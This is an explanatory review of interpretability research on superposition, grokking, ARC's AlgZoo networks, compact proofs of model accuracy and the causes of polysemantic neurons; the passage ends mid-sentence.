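The training objective also weighted reproducing the original layers' outputs 100 times as heavily as reproducing the final answer, whereas Lindner and colleagues weighted the two equally. The heavier weight discourages a compressed model from switching to a more compact encoding, so 12 might reflect the compiled program more than the task. The transformers trained from scratch are evidence against this, since they had no compiled program to reproduce and still ended up with about 12.

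Dropout also reduces a network's spare room. When Bereska and colleagues applied it to networks with a single hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons, the number of effective features fell by up to half, most sharply in the narrow networks. They suggest that networks spread a feature over several neurons, which protects it against dropout but leaves fewer neurons for other features.

In the modular addition networks, by contrast, dropout raised the number of frequencies. The two results may be compatible, because a layer of 512 neurons has room for redundant frequencies, while a narrow network that keeps spare copies of some features may not have room for others.

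### The same width before and after grokking

The room a network needs can also change while its width stays the same. Bereska and colleagues trained a small network to add modulo 53, using 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. Each number has a 12-dimensional embedding, which is enough for six circles, and a layer of 48 neurons combines the two embeddings. The researchers estimated the number of effective features at 100 points during training, and it dropped sharply just when the network began to answer unseen pairs correctly.

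They interpret this as a change of strategy, in which the network first stores many separate associations between pairs and answers in superposition, then replaces them with a compact representation of the rule. The local learning coefficient, a second measure of complexity, depends on how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. It correlated strongly with the feature count (r = 0.91) but declined smoothly.

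An earlier Anthropic study, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), showed directly that networks can store memorised examples in superposition. The researchers trained toy networks to compress inputs with 10,000 possible features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature was zero 99.9% of the time, so a typical input had about ten nonzero features. The networks trained repeatedly on a fixed set of T examples, unlike those of Elhage and colleagues, which received an endless supply of fresh inputs.

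With few training examples, the feature directions looked disorderly, but the T compressed examples sat at the corners of a regular polygon. Each example took up 2/T of a dimension, as if it were a feature. With about 5,000 examples or more, the networks stored five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. In between, neither the features nor the examples were neatly arranged, and the error on new inputs rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent.

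Memorised examples suit superposition well because a feature such as "this is training example 417" is active on only one example, so two such features are never active together. Henighan and colleagues make the same point about a language model that memorises passages of text. Giving each passage its own neuron would be very wasteful, and passages that never occur together can share neurons without interfering.

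Two outside researchers replicated the main findings for comments published with the paper. Adam Jermyn saw the same regimes, but his networks switched to the real features at about 20,000 examples, and nobody could explain the difference from the paper's result. He also found that the switch came once each feature had appeared in the data roughly ten times, regardless of the strength of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. When he repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored that example and four real features instead of the usual five, so memorised examples and general features compete for the same dimensions.

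Superposition persisted in Anthropic's networks even after they learned the real features. They still held five features in two dimensions, because the real features were sparse too. The waves that a modular addition network uses are dense. Memorising addition modulo 53 as a lookup table involves about 1,124 features, each active on one training pair, or 23 for every neuron in the layer. Calculating the answer involves only a few circles, which need perhaps ten dimensions. With the same layer and training data, superposition pressure is therefore high while the network memorises and practically absent once it calculates.

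The evidence for the drop comes from one network trained from one random starting point. The drop may also mark when the lookup table disappeared rather than when the network discovered the rule. Nanda and colleagues divide this kind of training into memorisation, formation of the general circuit, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes what the network had memorised. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps during the cleanup, after the circuit has formed. An estimate of effective features would count both the lookup table and the circuit while both exist. The count after the fall may still be too high, because sparse autoencoders tend to split a circle into many short arcs.

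Even among networks that have learned the rule, the number of directions needed varies. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), a case study of which frequencies modular addition networks end up using, reports that a few circles in the embedding survive training while the signals of all the others decay almost to zero. How many survive depends partly on how the network is trained. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares two training methods on networks that add modulo 31. Networks trained with Adam, a standard method, need 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy, while those trained with an alternative called DFC need 9.3. Each frequency takes two directions, so these averages correspond to about 13 and 19 directions.

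Adding neurons can also increase the number of features a network learns, including features the task doesn't need. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) proves that networks with one hidden layer that add several numbers modulo a prime p learn every available frequency if they have enough neurons. For four numbers modulo 47, the theorem's threshold is 2,944 neurons. A trained network of that size used all 23 frequencies, with each neuron tuned to just one.

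A network that uses more frequencies than it needs can drop some when its embedding is narrowed. In principle, it can keep just one circle, like Pearce and colleagues' five-neuron network. With one circle modulo 53, the right answer still scores highest, but only by a small margin (1 against 0.993 for the nearest wrong answers). One circle needs at least two dimensions. Above that minimum, narrowing the embedding would force circles to overlap only if the network couldn't work with fewer of them.

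### More tasks in the same width

Giving a network more to do should use up spare room without changing the network's size. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on several operations at once, all modulo 97. Every network learned x + y and xy, and some also learned x² + y². Each network had two layers of 256 neurons and between 303,000 and 315,000 parameters. The residual stream was 128 wide, as in the modular addition network. The operations shared everything except the last step, where each had its own readout matrix to score the 97 possible answers.

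All the networks trained with weight decay learned all their tasks, though networks with several tasks learned more slowly than networks with one. With the strongest weight decay, addition alone took 2,500 to 3,100 training steps. It took about 13,000 when the network also learned multiplication, and between 14,000 and 31,000 with all three operations.

This probably did not make dimensions scarce. Multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime can be reduced to addition. Modulo 97, every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents modulo 96. A network can therefore multiply by adding angles, and it can compute x² + y² using waves in x² and y². If each operation uses five frequencies, as addition did in Nanda and colleagues' network, the three together need 30 of the 128 directions, at two directions per frequency.

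The network has less spare room where information about both inputs meets. The highest estimate for a single operation was 60 directions. At that rate, three operations would need 180, more than the residual stream has. The real demand is probably between 30 and 180, but Xu's measurements do not establish where in that range it falls, because they cover the network's weights and how they changed during training.

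Xu reports that the readout matrices for different operations are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity always below 0.08 in absolute value, and concludes that the readouts are geometrically separate. A near-zero cosine between two whole matrices does not show that each operation has its own dimensions, because both matrices can read from the same dimensions while positive and negative agreements for different answers cancel out. Each matrix has 12,416 entries, and two random matrices of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.01. The similarity was near zero throughout training, including at the start, when the matrices were still random.

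In another test, Xu measured how much each weight matrix had changed since the start of training and kept only the 64 strongest directions of that change. Accuracy fell to chance, compared with above 99% when all 128 were kept. The change is the trained matrix minus the random starting matrix. The random matrix uses all 128 directions, so the difference must use at least 98 even if the trained matrix uses only 30. Cutting the change to 64 directions therefore leaves part of the starting noise in place, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the trained network uses all its dimensions.

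"Superposition" in the paper's subtitle refers to several algorithms sharing the same directions in parameter space, which Xu explicitly distinguishes from features overlapping in a layer's activations. Xu recorded the weights throughout training, found the main directions in which they had moved, and rebuilt the trained network from its starting point using only a few of those directions. On average, four to eight were enough for the rebuilt network to perform all its tasks. Networks with three tasks generally needed no more directions than those with two, and Xu infers from this that the algorithms share directions. Each direction is a combined change to all 300,000 or so weights, so the number of directions is weak evidence of how many features overlap.

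These tasks would be a poor test for overlapping activations even if the network had run out of dimensions. The network answers every question about every pair of numbers, so it needs the waves for addition, multiplication and squares on every input. Adding tasks in this way increases the number of features per dimension but leaves each feature as dense as before, so the network would still gain little from overlap.

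Other multitask studies share this design. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), one network takes a pair of seven-bit numbers and outputs the results of several arithmetic or logical rules at once. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) uses the same three operations as Xu, but it increases the width of the shared part from 128 to 256, which adds room instead of removing it.

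### Tasks that take turns

Features are sparse only if each input requires just some of the tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) uses such a setup. Its transformer has one layer and a residual stream of width 128. The input is a number, then a separate token for an operation such as plus or times, then another number. All the arithmetic is modulo 97.

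The network learned addition, subtraction or multiplication from 30% of the possible pairs when it was trained on one elementary operation at a time. It needed more than 30% to learn all three together, and multiplication improved more slowly than the other two. Furuta and colleagues suspect that the operations need conflicting representations.

A further experiment suggests that addition and multiplication do use different features. The researchers froze the embedding from a network that had learned one operation and trained a new network around it on another operation. An addition embedding helped the new network learn subtraction, and vice versa. Frozen embeddings hindered learning when transferred between either of these operations and multiplication, and in some combinations the new network failed to generalise even when trained on 90% of the pairs.

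The network that learned all three operations had an embedding that combined both patterns, with the few strong frequencies of addition on top of the even spread over *all* frequencies that multiplication produces. Such a spread seems to call for a great many dimensions, but it need not. A circle in the exponents, the kind that turns multiplication into addition, has exactly equal weight at every ordinary frequency. The even spread could therefore come from a handful of circles. Furuta and colleagues did not try to work out the multiplication algorithm in full, so this remains a conjecture. (They too use the word "superposition", for a mixture of Fourier patterns in the weights.)

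More tasks also don't always mean more features. The network could not learn a² + ab + b² from 30% of the pairs when trained on that expression alone, but also training it on a² + b² and (a + b)² helped it generalise. The researchers infer that the three expressions need the same representations. Related tasks can share features, so the number of tasks is a poor guide to how much room they take up.

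The operation token makes features sparse only in part of the network. The embedding of 17 is the same vector for every operation, so it has to contain the waves for all of them. Nothing at the first number's position can depend on the operation either, because the operation token comes after it and this transformer cannot attend to later tokens. At the last position, where the network gives its answer, it could switch off the waves that the current operation doesn't use. Each operation's features would then be active on a third of inputs.

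Three operations with five frequencies each still need only 30 directions for their waves. At that rate, a network would need more than 128 directions only once it had learned 13 unrelated operations, and each operation's features would then be active on about 8% of inputs at the last position. When features were about that rare, all the neurons in Elhage and colleagues' small networks became polysemantic. Overlap between operations might be easier to manage here than in the toy models, because two operations are never active on the same input.

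The networks in the dropout experiment also had a selector. Three of their 15 inputs select one of three tasks, and the other 12 supply four random bits for each task. The network must output whether the selected task's four bits contain an odd number of ones. The bits for the other two tasks still vary from example to example, so only what the network computes from them can become sparse. Bereska and colleagues varied the width and the amount of dropout but kept the number of tasks at three.

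With a selector, each added task brings new features and makes the existing ones rarer. Both changes increase superposition pressure, so varying the number of tasks would not separate their effects. To separate them, an experimenter could keep the number of tasks fixed and change either how often each one comes up or the width.

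## Are small networks that lack spare room still readable?

The modular addition network is small and has spare room, and either property could explain why researchers were able to read it. Small networks with little spare room could help separate these explanations. If researchers can read those networks just as easily, smallness probably matters more than spare room.

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. Even the largest has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the modular addition network. Yet the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has only 32 parameters. The next largest that ARC spent substantial effort on has 432, and ARC says it failed to fully understand that one.

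### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.4, 1.5, 0.9, 0.2, the right answer is the third position. The network reads the numbers one at a time, and its only memory is a hidden state h, a list of d ReLU neurons:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Ahₜ + bxₜ)

scores = Chₙ

Here xₜ is the number that arrives at step t. The matrix A connects the neurons to one another, b feeds in the new number, and C turns the final state into one score for each of the n positions. The position with the highest score is the answer. ARC analysed three sizes:

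| Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Neurons per number | Parameters | ReLU operations per sequence | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 10 | 4 | about 99.99% | Fully |
| 4 | 3 | 1.3 | 32 | 12 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 1.6 | 432 | 160 | 95.3% | No |

ARC counts a network as explained only if someone can estimate its accuracy from the weights, without running it on examples. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. The easier of its two tests compares the estimate with random sampling. Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random sequences takes about 29 million multiplications and gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A good mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation.

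Surprise accounting, the harder test, counts the bits of information in everything that had to be checked for the explanation, then adds any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it.

### Two networks with no neurons to spare

ARC's hand-built version of the 10-parameter network does the task with two neurons. After the first number, the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), so one stores the number if it is positive and the other stores its size if it is negative. After the second number, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The output weights subtract one from the other, giving the first position a score of x₁ − x₀ and the second a score of x₀ − x₁, so the smaller number gets the higher score.

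The trained network has the same pattern of signs but slightly uneven weights. Its score difference is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions of the input plane the input is in. In four of the regions, the answer is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the answer should switch, and in those two regions the coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. The switch therefore happens almost exactly on the line, and the network errs on about 1 input in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured.

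ARC's surprise accounting puts this explanation at about 40 bits: 14 for checking ten signs and four sizes, 4 for checking the larger coefficient in four regions, and 22 for checking the near-equality in the other two. ARC considers this total a plausible match for the optimisation that training had to do, since the near-equality probably did not arise by chance.

This network has no spare neurons. A single ReLU neuron would output zero either for every positive first number or for every negative one, so it could not tell those numbers apart. A network can therefore have the fewest neurons its task allows and still be completely explained, at least when it is small enough for researchers to check every region.

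The 32-parameter network similarly has little spare room. Before the last number arrives, it must store two numbers that may each be positive or negative, which takes all four neurons if each number uses two. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases, and its estimates were about as efficient as sampling. It is less certain that this amounts to full understanding.

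Checking regions soon becomes impossible as the network grows. Each ReLU operation can be on or off, so four operations allow at most 16 patterns and 12 allow 4,096. With 160 operations, the limit is about 10⁴⁸. ARC says brute force no longer works on the 432-parameter network because of this growth with depth. Yet that network has slightly more neurons per input number than the two smaller ones.

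### Five neurons that ARC could decode

For the 432-parameter network, ARC turned to the usual method of looking for features in the hidden state. Five of the 16 neurons have strong incoming connections from only a few others. After rescaling, and rounding the weights to whole numbers, these neurons update as follows when a number x arrives:

- neuron 2 becomes ReLU(n₂ + n₄)
- neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)
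- neuron 7 becomes ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)
- neuron 6 becomes ReLU(n₂ − x)
- neuron 1 becomes ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

The sequence 0.4, 1.5, 0.9, 0.2 produces these values:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

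The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step (or zero, if all were negative), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number raises it.

Neuron 7 holds the gap between the running maximum and the newest number. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison but uses only neuron 2, which is one step out of date, so neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the newest one. Neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. ARC calls the quantities in neurons 6 and 1 leave-one-out maxima, because each is the largest of all the numbers except one, minus the newest number.

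The last row of the table shows how leave-one-out maxima could be useful to a network. Neuron 1 holds 0.7, and adding back the newest number, 0.2, gives 0.9, the second-largest number in the sequence, because neuron 1 left out the largest. Neurons 6 and 7 both give 1.5, the largest number. In a full set of ten leave-one-out maxima, nine would equal the largest number, and the other would show where the largest number is and how big the second-largest is.

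ARC extended this pattern by hand into a 22-neuron network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and answers correctly 99% of the time. The trained network has only 16 neurons and reaches 95.3% accuracy. Most of its other 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to those in its own design. ARC also has not dealt with the errors from rounding the weights, which matter more in the more complicated neurons.

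### Did the network run out of room?

ARC does not use superposition to explain the 16-neuron network's lower accuracy, its dense connections or the failure to decode the leave-one-out maxima, and there are several problems with doing so. The argument would be that if the algorithm needs 22 neurons, training might have put the maxima in superposition to fit them into 16.

Nobody has shown that 22 neurons is the minimum. The ten leave-one-out maxima are ten numbers, so 16 dimensions could store them all. ARC's hand-built network needs more because it has to compute them step by step with ReLU neurons, and a cleverer design might need fewer. It also has 726 parameters, compared with 432 for the trained network. Because only one of the two networks was trained, the difference in accuracy could reflect what training tends to find as much as what 16 neurons can hold.

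Whether these features are suited to superposition depends on how one writes them. In the form that ARC decoded, they are dense. Neuron 7, for example, is zero at the end of a sequence only if the last number is the largest, so it is active on about nine sequences in ten. Going by the toy models, a network short of room would drop some of these features instead of overlapping them. But one can write the same information as the overall maximum and ten differences, each equal to the maximum minus one leave-one-out maximum. In a typical sequence, only the difference for the position of the largest number is nonzero. Each difference is therefore active a tenth of the time and never together with another, which makes the differences very good candidates for sharing dimensions.

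The trained network may not use all ten maxima in either form. To find the second-largest number, it only has to keep track of the two largest numbers so far and their positions. Dense connections don't prove that features overlap, since they can also come from features that don't line up with individual neurons or from an algorithm in which each step depends on many quantities.

In the comments on the forum copy of *AlgZoo*, one reader fitted the input that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the hidden state with a formula that uses only the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest arrived. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance overall, and about 95% in some subsets. The result agrees with ARC's account, because a leave-one-out maximum switches from the largest number to the second-largest depending on when the largest arrived. The formula also covers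 neuron 8, which ARC's account did not. The commenter had only a partial explanation of how the weights produce this behaviour, and had not yet looked at ten of the other neurons.

A second reader, Martin Keane, found that switching off almost any neuron badly damaged accuracy, so the network has no idle neurons. It may still need fewer than 16 separate dimensions, because several neurons can share in representing one quantity and each be indispensable to it.

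Keane also set every number in a sequence to zero except the two largest, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. The eight smaller numbers must therefore cause the errors, although they are irrelevant to the answer. The experiment can't distinguish between interference, where traces of these numbers leak into the quantities that matter, and imperfect comparisons that sometimes let a smaller number through.

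With only two numbers left in the sequence, Keane could follow the hidden state more easily. The hidden state moves along a spiral over time, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. The modular addition network similarly represents numbers as positions of a clock hand. The hand needs only two dimensions to mark ten positions, so this part of the algorithm uses much less room than ten separate maxima would.

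The spiral barely distinguishes a sequence from the same sequence with its largest and second-largest numbers swapped. A correction about a quarter of the spiral's size separates them by lowering the score of the largest number's position and raising the score of the second-largest number's position. Keane found that the correction lies in much the same small subspace as the spiral. The correction's main direction has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the spiral's second direction, and its second direction has a cosine similarity of 0.67 with the spiral's first.

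Two computations therefore share dimensions in this network, which is the closest thing to direct evidence of crowding. But this sharing differs from the kind the toy models describe. The spiral and the correction are both present on every input, and the output weights act on their sum, so the correction works because it overlaps with the spiral. To call this superposition, we would need to show that the network has to separate the two again and makes errors when it does.

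Keane's later analysis also found that the network used few dimensions. With the set of active neurons fixed at each step, the rest of the calculation is linear, so a single matrix maps the state just after the second of the two numbers to the final scores. When the largest number came first, three directions of this matrix explained 94–98% of the variance in the scores. When it came second, one direction explained 87–93%. But each of the 90 ways to place two numbers in ten positions has its own matrix, and together these matrices could use many more directions than any one of them does. The analysis also leaves out the smaller numbers, which cause all the errors.

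### Two standards of understanding

Researchers judged the roomy modular addition network and the tight network by different standards, so these cases don't show that they understand the first but not the second. Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by altering the network's activations and running it on examples. ARC would not accept this as a mechanistic estimate, which must come from the weights. Another participant in the forum discussion asked Keane to turn his description into such an estimate, and reminded him that he would have to deduce correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

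ARC knows about the earlier work on modular addition but still does not think the field is close to fully understanding networks like its own. For most of the larger networks in the collection, ARC would regard an estimate that merely matches sampling as a major breakthrough.

The 432-parameter network is partly readable by the looser standard. ARC found formulas for 5 of its 16 neurons, a smaller share than the 433 of 512 for which Nanda and colleagues found a good fit in the modular addition network. But the 432-parameter network also applies its neurons ten times in succession, while the modular addition network has one layer of attention and one of neurons, so depth is as plausible an explanation for the difference as spare room.

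### Sixty-four numbers in 32 dimensions

A transformer with a single layer avoids the problem of depth. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 such transformers to report the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head, no neuron layer and about 8,300 parameters. The 64 numbers in the vocabulary can't all have perpendicular directions because the residual stream has only 32 dimensions. The transformers still answer correctly 99.92% of the time on average.

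These networks were quite readable, despite having twice as many numbers as dimensions. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, then copies what it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention weight by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, and the others are much smaller, 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets most of the rest.

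The table of attention scores for all pairs of numbers is nearly rank one, with a largest singular value of about 7,800 and a second-largest of about 13. The head therefore needs only one direction, which represents a number's size, and a width of 32 is more than enough for that.

Copying is more demanding, since the network has to produce 64 different answers from 32 dimensions. If each number is a separate feature, the features must overlap. But a network can instead use the fact that numbers are ordered. Suppose it stores a number t in two dimensions as (t, 1) and gives each possible answer c the score 2ct − c². This equals t² − (t − c)², which is largest when c = t. Two dimensions can therefore be enough to copy any number of ordered values, so a vocabulary larger than the width does not prove that the network is crowded.

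It remains unclear which method the trained networks use. Gross and colleagues could see that copying works, because nearly every number raises its own score more than any other. The exceptions are the numbers up to about 6, which matter only when all four inputs are that small, in about one sequence in 7,000. But they did not work out how the weights copy 64 numbers through 32 dimensions. The part of the network they understood best needed only one direction, while numbers may have to overlap in the part they could not explain in detail.

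### Proofs and the cost of noise

Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether their understanding was good enough to prove something. They used it to derive guaranteed lower bounds on accuracy, aiming for proofs that take much less computation than running the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences. They tried 102 strategies, and some of the main ones gave these results:

| Strategy | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
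|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check the attention, copying and direct paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group together all sufficiently small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also treat the attention scores as one direction plus an error | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Also bound that error more cheaply | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. It works because attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on every sequence with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. Each later proof relies on more of the interpretation and checks less of the network's behaviour case by case, but the guarantee becomes much weaker.

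The guarantees weaken because the interpretation is only approximately true. The attention scores are one clean pattern plus a small leftover with no recognised structure, so a proof has to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the actual error in the scores was small, but the worst-case bound was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless.

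The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, which involves three successive sums over 32 dimensions. If every entry in the matrices were an independent error of size 1 with a random sign, a typical entry in the product would have a size of about 181. If the signs instead lined up so that no terms cancelled, it would be 32,768.

Superposition is one possible source of such noise. The embedding has to support copying as well as attention, so some of what looks like noise in the attention scores may be information that copying needs. But Gross and colleagues do not trace the noise to overlapping features. The noise also appears in a circuit that needs only one of its 32 dimensions, so spare room evidently does not guarantee weights clean enough for a short proof. They speculate that networks may often have no short, understandable reason why small errors do not build up.

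One suggested way around the problem is to ask how errors *typically* combine instead of assuming the worst. ARC's mechanistic estimates do this, and in 2026 ARC reported its first clear success. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of a network with random weights by passing an approximate probability distribution through its layers. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain stack of neuron layers.) On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

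A random network has learned no features, so the absence of superposition can't explain why width helps ARC's method there. The method first treats activations as normally distributed, then tracks the simplest departures from that. The approximation is good in a wide random layer because each neuron sums many unrelated contributions. Training can make particular, more complicated departures important, and ARC would have to find out which ones to track.

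The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), lists both narrow networks and trained networks as open problems. When ARC later announced a contest to improve the estimates for random networks, it explained that trained networks remain difficult even when they are tiny. This kind of estimate might therefore fail on the 432-parameter network, which is both narrow and trained, even if none of its features overlapped.

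## Does spare room by itself make neurons readable?

A network with room to keep its feature directions perpendicular may still have neurons that are hard to read. For a neuron to respond to only one feature, the feature directions must also line up with the neurons. Spare room makes this alignment possible, but architecture and training determine whether it happens.

### Perpendicular features, mixed neurons

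Suppose that a layer with two neurons stores two features in perpendicular directions, but that these directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons:

neuron 1 = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

neuron 2 = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Each neuron responds equally strongly to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the features aren't in superposition, because there are two dimensions for two features and the feature directions are orthogonal. Adding the two neurons' activations and dividing by √2 gives f₁ exactly. Subtracting neuron 1's activation from neuron 2's and dividing by √2 gives f₂. Both readouts work even when both features are active.

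Extra width alone doesn't make neurons readable. If 1,000 neurons represent 100 features along perpendicular but randomly chosen directions, every neuron responds a little to all 100. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the feature directions rather than by the neurons.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) treats polysemantic neurons in general as a consequence of this freedom to choose coordinates. Its example is a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Lawrence Chan, in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, doubts that misalignment explains the clearest cases in language models, where a neuron responds strongly to things that are almost certainly unrelated.

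### Which layers favour their own neurons

A layer has a preferred basis, also called a privileged basis, if something in the architecture or the training treats its individual coordinates differently from other directions. In a transformer, the neuron layers have one because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input. The residual stream has none, at least in theory. The queries and keys inside a standard attention head also have none, because the head compares them by taking dot products, which stay the same if both are rotated in the same way.

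Therefore, nothing in the modular addition network's architecture favors giving each wave its own coordinate in the residual stream, even though 118 of the 128 dimensions are unused.

Even a neuron layer may favor alignment only weakly. In the 45-degree example, a ReLU would turn neuron 1's negative values into zero. Whenever f₂ is larger than f₁, the layer would then output only the sum of the two features, and later layers couldn't separate them. Simple changes can prevent this. If the features lie between 0 and 1, a bias of 0.71 keeps neuron 1 from going negative. Alternatively, a third neuron could hold ReLU((f₂ − f₁)/√2), the part that neuron 1 loses, so spare neurons can make a mixed code easier to maintain.

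Chan adds that sparse features weaken the preference further. In the same example, suppose both neurons have a ReLU and no bias, and the network reads f₁ as √2 × neuron 1 and f₂ as √2 × (neuron 2 − neuron 1). Both readouts are exact when at most one feature is active, but wrong when both are active; for example, the values 0.7 and 0.4 come out as 0.3 and 0.8. Sparse features are rarely active together, so these errors may add too little loss to outweigh regularisation (any penalty that training adds to discourage certain solutions) or the random noise of training.

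### Features that compete for dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, ask how a network should divide its dimensions among features when it can't fit them all. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i. This is the same fraction of a dimension that Elhage and colleagues measured in their toy networks. It ranges from 0 to 1 for each feature, and the total can't exceed the number of dimensions.

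Features therefore compete for dimensions. At the best allocation, giving slightly more of a dimension to any partly represented feature would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets a whole dimension if even the last small increase reduces the loss by more than this amount, and gets nothing if even the first would reduce it by less.

Features share capacity when each increase in capacity helps a feature less than the last, because the network then performs best with capacity spread across features. When each increase helps more than the last, the network performs best if it represents some features fully and ignores the others.

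Scherlis and colleagues solve exactly the case where a network must compute a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, with fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares its input, and the network adds up the results. A neuron that receives both x₁ and x₂ also produces an x₁x₂ term, which is not part of the answer. Sparsity makes this error rare, because the term is zero unless both features are active.

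Features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values. For a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of the feature's fourth power. If a feature is active with probability p and, when active, is equally likely to take any value in a range centred on zero, its kurtosis is 1.8/p. Such features can therefore share dimensions only if they are active on fewer than 60% of inputs.

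Take six such features, each active on 20% of inputs, and three neurons. The kurtosis is 9. If five features have weight 1, the formulas allocate capacity to the sixth as follows:

| Weight of the sixth feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| below about 0.36 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| above about 1.82 | 1 | 0.4 |

The waves in the modular addition network have a kurtosis of about 1.5. In this model, features with that kurtosis would never share a dimension, however few dimensions were available. The model assumes a different task and independent features, and the waves are not independent. Still, in both this model and the earlier toy networks, features that are nearly always active have little to gain from overlap.

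Capacity doesn't measure whether features align with neurons. Rotating a layer leaves every dot product between feature directions unchanged, so both features in the 45-degree example have a capacity of 1. The squaring network also works equally well when its neurons aren't aligned with features. If its two neurons receive (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2, the unwanted products cancel when the network adds the squares, leaving exactly x₁² + x₂². Scherlis and colleagues acknowledge that rotation also causes polysemanticity but leave it out of their study.

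### Two features on one neuron by accident

Rotation spreads features over many neurons. A neuron can also end up representing two whole features while other neurons are unused. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* and attribute it to the random initial weights.

An earlier report on the project, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a network much like Elhage and colleagues' toy model. The network encodes n features in m hidden neurons, where m is at least n, and reconstructs them with a ReLU and no biases. During training, only one feature is active at a time, always with value 1. The loss includes an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations.

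The network can restore every feature perfectly either by giving each one its own neuron or by putting two features on one neuron with opposite signs, as in the two-feature code. Each feature has a single weight of size 1 in both solutions, so the penalty is also the same. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't favor either solution.

Which neuron ends up representing a feature depends on the starting weights. At first, each feature has a small random connection to every neuron. Because representing the feature reduces the error, training strengthens each connection in proportion to its size, while the L1 penalty weakens all of them at the same constant rate. Connections above a threshold grow and the others shrink. Leaving out constant factors, the threshold is λ/(1 − |w|²), where λ is the strength of the penalty and |w|² is the sum of the feature's squared weights. With λ = 0.01, the threshold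 is 0.1 when |w|² is 0.9 and 0.5 when |w|² reaches 0.98. As the threshold rises, connections fall below it one after another until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one with the strongest connection at the start.

Two features start with the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m). In half of them the two connections have the same sign. The features then interfere with each other, and at least one of them loses the neuron. In the other half the signs are opposite, so the features don't interfere and nothing separates them. This leaves about n²/(4m) shared neurons. For 256 features:

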